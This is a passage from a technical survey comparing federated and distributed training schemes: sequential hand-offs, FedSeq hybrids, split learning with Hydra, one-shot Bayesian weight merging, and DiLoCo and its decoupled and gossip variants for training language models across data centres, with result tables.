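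The length of each visit also matters. Twenty steps on batches of 20 images is 400 images per visit. In the four-site experiments of Song and colleagues, the model trained on all of a site's roughly 12,500 CIFAR-10 images on every visit, about 30 times as many. In those experiments, averaging clearly beat the plain cyclic hand-off at $\alpha=0.1$. Li and Lyu's hand-off improved when they raised the number of local steps from one to five, but got worse when they raised it from five to ten.

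Learning rates and scoring may explain some of the remaining difference. Comparing both schemes at the learning rate that suits averaging puts the hand-off at a disadvantage. Li and Lyu also averaged accuracy over the last 100 rounds on a shared test set, so they didn't have to pick a version of the model. The cyclic scheme of Sheller and colleagues lost the most performance when a version had to be picked without shared validation patients.

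### Hand-offs inside an average

Sequential hand-offs and parallel averaging can also be combined. *Speeding up Heterogeneous Federated Learning with Sequentially Trained Superclients* (Zaccone, Rizzardi and colleagues, 2022) introduces *FedSeq*, which puts sources with different data into groups. In each round, every participating group passes a copy of the model from member to member, and the server then averages the groups' copies. The hand-off inside a group imitates training on a larger and more balanced data set, and the averaging prevents the last member of any one group from dominating. In a variant, *FedSeqInter*, groups also pass their copies on to other groups, and the server averages only at long intervals.

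Zaccone and colleagues compared these methods with federated averaging and its corrections on 500 sources. The table gives accuracy in per cent when each source holds a single class. *FedDyn*, another correction, adjusts each source's loss during training so that the local and joint optima gradually line up.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 71.4 | 42.7 |
| FedProx | 71.4 | 42.7 |
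| SCAFFOLD | 79.0 | 42.0 |
| FedDyn | 83.3 | did not converge |
| FedSeq | 82.2 | 46.0 |
| FedSeqInter | 82.7 | 50.3 |
| Pooled training | 85.7 | 55.1 |

FedProx matched plain averaging to the second decimal, so its penalty was presumably too weak to matter. SCAFFOLD helped on one collection but not the other. The hybrids beat plain averaging on both. FedSeq also took fewer rounds, reaching 70% of the pooled model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 594, compared with 4,036 for plain averaging. But a round takes as long as its longest chain, so FedSeq saves no time when a group has seven or more members.

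Every source first trains the same untrained network for ten epochs. The server then estimates each source's mix of classes from its network's predictions on a small public set of images, and uses the estimates to form the groups. This step reveals something about each source's data, and it was nearly unnecessary. Random groups reached 81.9% on CIFAR-10 and 46.4% on CIFAR-100, within half a point of the chosen groups. With 50 sources per class on CIFAR-10, a random group is unlikely to consist of a single class. The choice might matter more in a consortium of ten hospitals.

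*Split federated learning* combines the schemes by layer. Devices too weak to train a whole network run only its lower layers and send the outputs to a server, which trains the upper layers. At the end of a round, the devices' lower layers are averaged as usual. But the server trains its single copy of the upper layers on one device's outputs after another, so that part of the network is handed from one data source to the next. Ramasesh and colleagues found that the upper layers are also the ones that change most when a network moves to a new task.

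Tsigkari, in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Split Federated Learning*, reports that when each device has mostly one class of image, the final model is better at the class held by the device the server processes last than at the class held by the first. Her remedy, *Hydra*, splits the top of the network into several heads. Each head trains on a group of devices with similar main classes, and the server merges the heads at the end of every round. With a ResNet on very uneven CIFAR-10 data, this raised accuracy after 100 rounds from 28% to 44% and nearly removed the differences between positions in the processing order.

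### Merging once

Some organisations cannot coordinate hundreds of rounds but could send in a finished model once. Plain averaging is risky in that case, because two networks trained separately for a long time may use different weights for the same purpose, and their average may not do what either network does. McClure, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues (2018), in *Distributed Weight Consolidation*, start all the sites from one trained network and use Bayes' rule to merge the results, much as elastic weight consolidation uses it for a hand-off.

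Each site stores two numbers for every weight, a mean $\mu_s$ and a variance $\sigma_s^2$ that expresses how uncertain the weight is after training there. The starting network has its own $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0^2$. For $S$ sites, the merged mean is

$$\mu=\frac{\sum_s \mu_s/\sigma_s^2-(S-1)\,\mu_0/\sigma_0^2}{\sum_s 1/\sigma_s^2-(S-1)/\sigma_0^2}$$

Every site's result already includes the information in the starting network, so a plain sum would count that information $S$ times. The subtraction removes the extra $S - 1$ copies. Suppose a weight starts at 0 with variance 1, site A moves it to 1 with variance 0.25, and site B moves it to 0.2 with variance 0.5. The merged value is (4 × 1 + 2 × 0.2) / (4 + 2 − 1), or 0.88. A plain average would give 0.6 because it ignores that A's data determine the weight more precisely than B's.

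McClure and colleagues tested parallel training on a network that divides brain scans into 50 labelled regions. They first trained the network on the first site's 956 scans. Three other sites, with 1,136, 183 and 120 scans, then each continued training a copy of it in parallel. The researchers merged the results and briefly trained the merged network on the first site's scans again. They compared it with networks passed from site to site once, in two different orders, and with an ensemble of four separate networks. The scores are average Dice scores in per cent, and those in the last column come from 893 scans from other institutions.

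| Scheme | Four training sites | Other institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 75.9 | 66.3 |
| Merged once | 76.0 | 65.6 |
| Merged, then trained again at the first site | 76.8 | 66.2 |
| Hand-off after the first site, largest to smallest | 74.9 | 63.3 |
| Hand-off after the first site, smallest to largest | 78.0 | 70.8 |
| Pooled training | 79.6 | 70.8 |

Merging did as well as the ensemble with a quarter as many networks to store and run, and it did not depend on a lucky order of sites. But the hand-off that ended at the site with the most scans clearly beat merging, and it matched pooled training on the scans from elsewhere. A group that can control the order and wait for each site to train in turn may therefore do better with a single pass through the sites. If it can do neither, merging once is a reasonable fallback, and the group can start another cycle from the merged network. McClure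 and colleagues proposed repeating the cycle this way but did not test it.

### Language models across data centres

Companies that could pool all their text have also taken up parallel training with infrequent averaging, but for a different reason. Power and cooling limits now push clusters of more than 100,000 AI chips beyond a single data centre (Shilov, 2026, *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers*). Standard training averages gradients across all machines after every step, which requires very fast links between them.

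*DiLoCo*, short for distributed low-communication training, averages much less often. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes it as a variant of federated averaging. Each of $M$ groups of machines, called *learners*, trains a copy of the model for $H$ steps with an Adam-type optimiser. The server then averages how far the copies have moved:

$$\Delta=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}(w-w_m)$$

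Federated averaging subtracts $\Delta$ from $w$, whereas DiLoCo treats $\Delta$ as a gradient and passes it to a second optimiser with momentum. Movement in directions the learners consistently share therefore builds up over the rounds. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), this gives a much better model than plain averaging.

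DiLoCo's learners train on separate shards of the same data mixture, so their copies of the model should drift apart far less than copies trained at different hospitals, which makes averaging easier. The results at this scale do not show how well DiLoCo would work if one learner had only Korean text and another only computer code.

A 2025 successor, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the weights into fragments and synchronises them at different moments to spread out the traffic. But its learners still advance in step, so one broken machine can hold up the rest. The decoupled version lets each learner train independently while a separate program collects fragments from whichever learners have reported. Douillard and colleagues compared it with standard training on a model with 5 billion weights and a trillion tokens of data. With eight learners and each fragment synchronised every 24 steps, it averaged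 69.8 on seven text tests and 58.8 on seven image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for standard training. Results were also about equal for models of up to 9 billion weights. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, the cluster did useful work 88% of the time with the decoupled version, compared with 58% for standard training that can continue on fewer chips after a failure.

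Douillard and colleagues showed how much the averaging itself matters by running a smaller model on two generations of chips with different speeds. When the program applied an update as soon as any single learner reported, it usually had only one copy to average, so training came close to a series of hand-offs between learners with outdated weights. The text score was 51.4, compared with 54.4 under full synchronisation, and the image score was 25.7, compared with 37.6. Waiting briefly for more learners to report raised the scores to 55.3 and 37.0 without leaving any machines idle.

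Google DeepMind (2026) used the decoupled version to train a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. At two bytes per weight, sending one copy of the model over such a link takes 40 to 100 seconds, far too long to repeat after every step. Sending one of 24 fragments takes two to four seconds.

*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) relaxes the averaging further, replacing exact synchronisation with approximate mixing that only limits how much the copies differ. Machines spend less time waiting, failed connections do less damage, and the model learns at a rate comparable or nearly identical to DiLoCo's. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* instead examines whether techniques for merging separately trained models could reduce the interference between copies when a server averages them.
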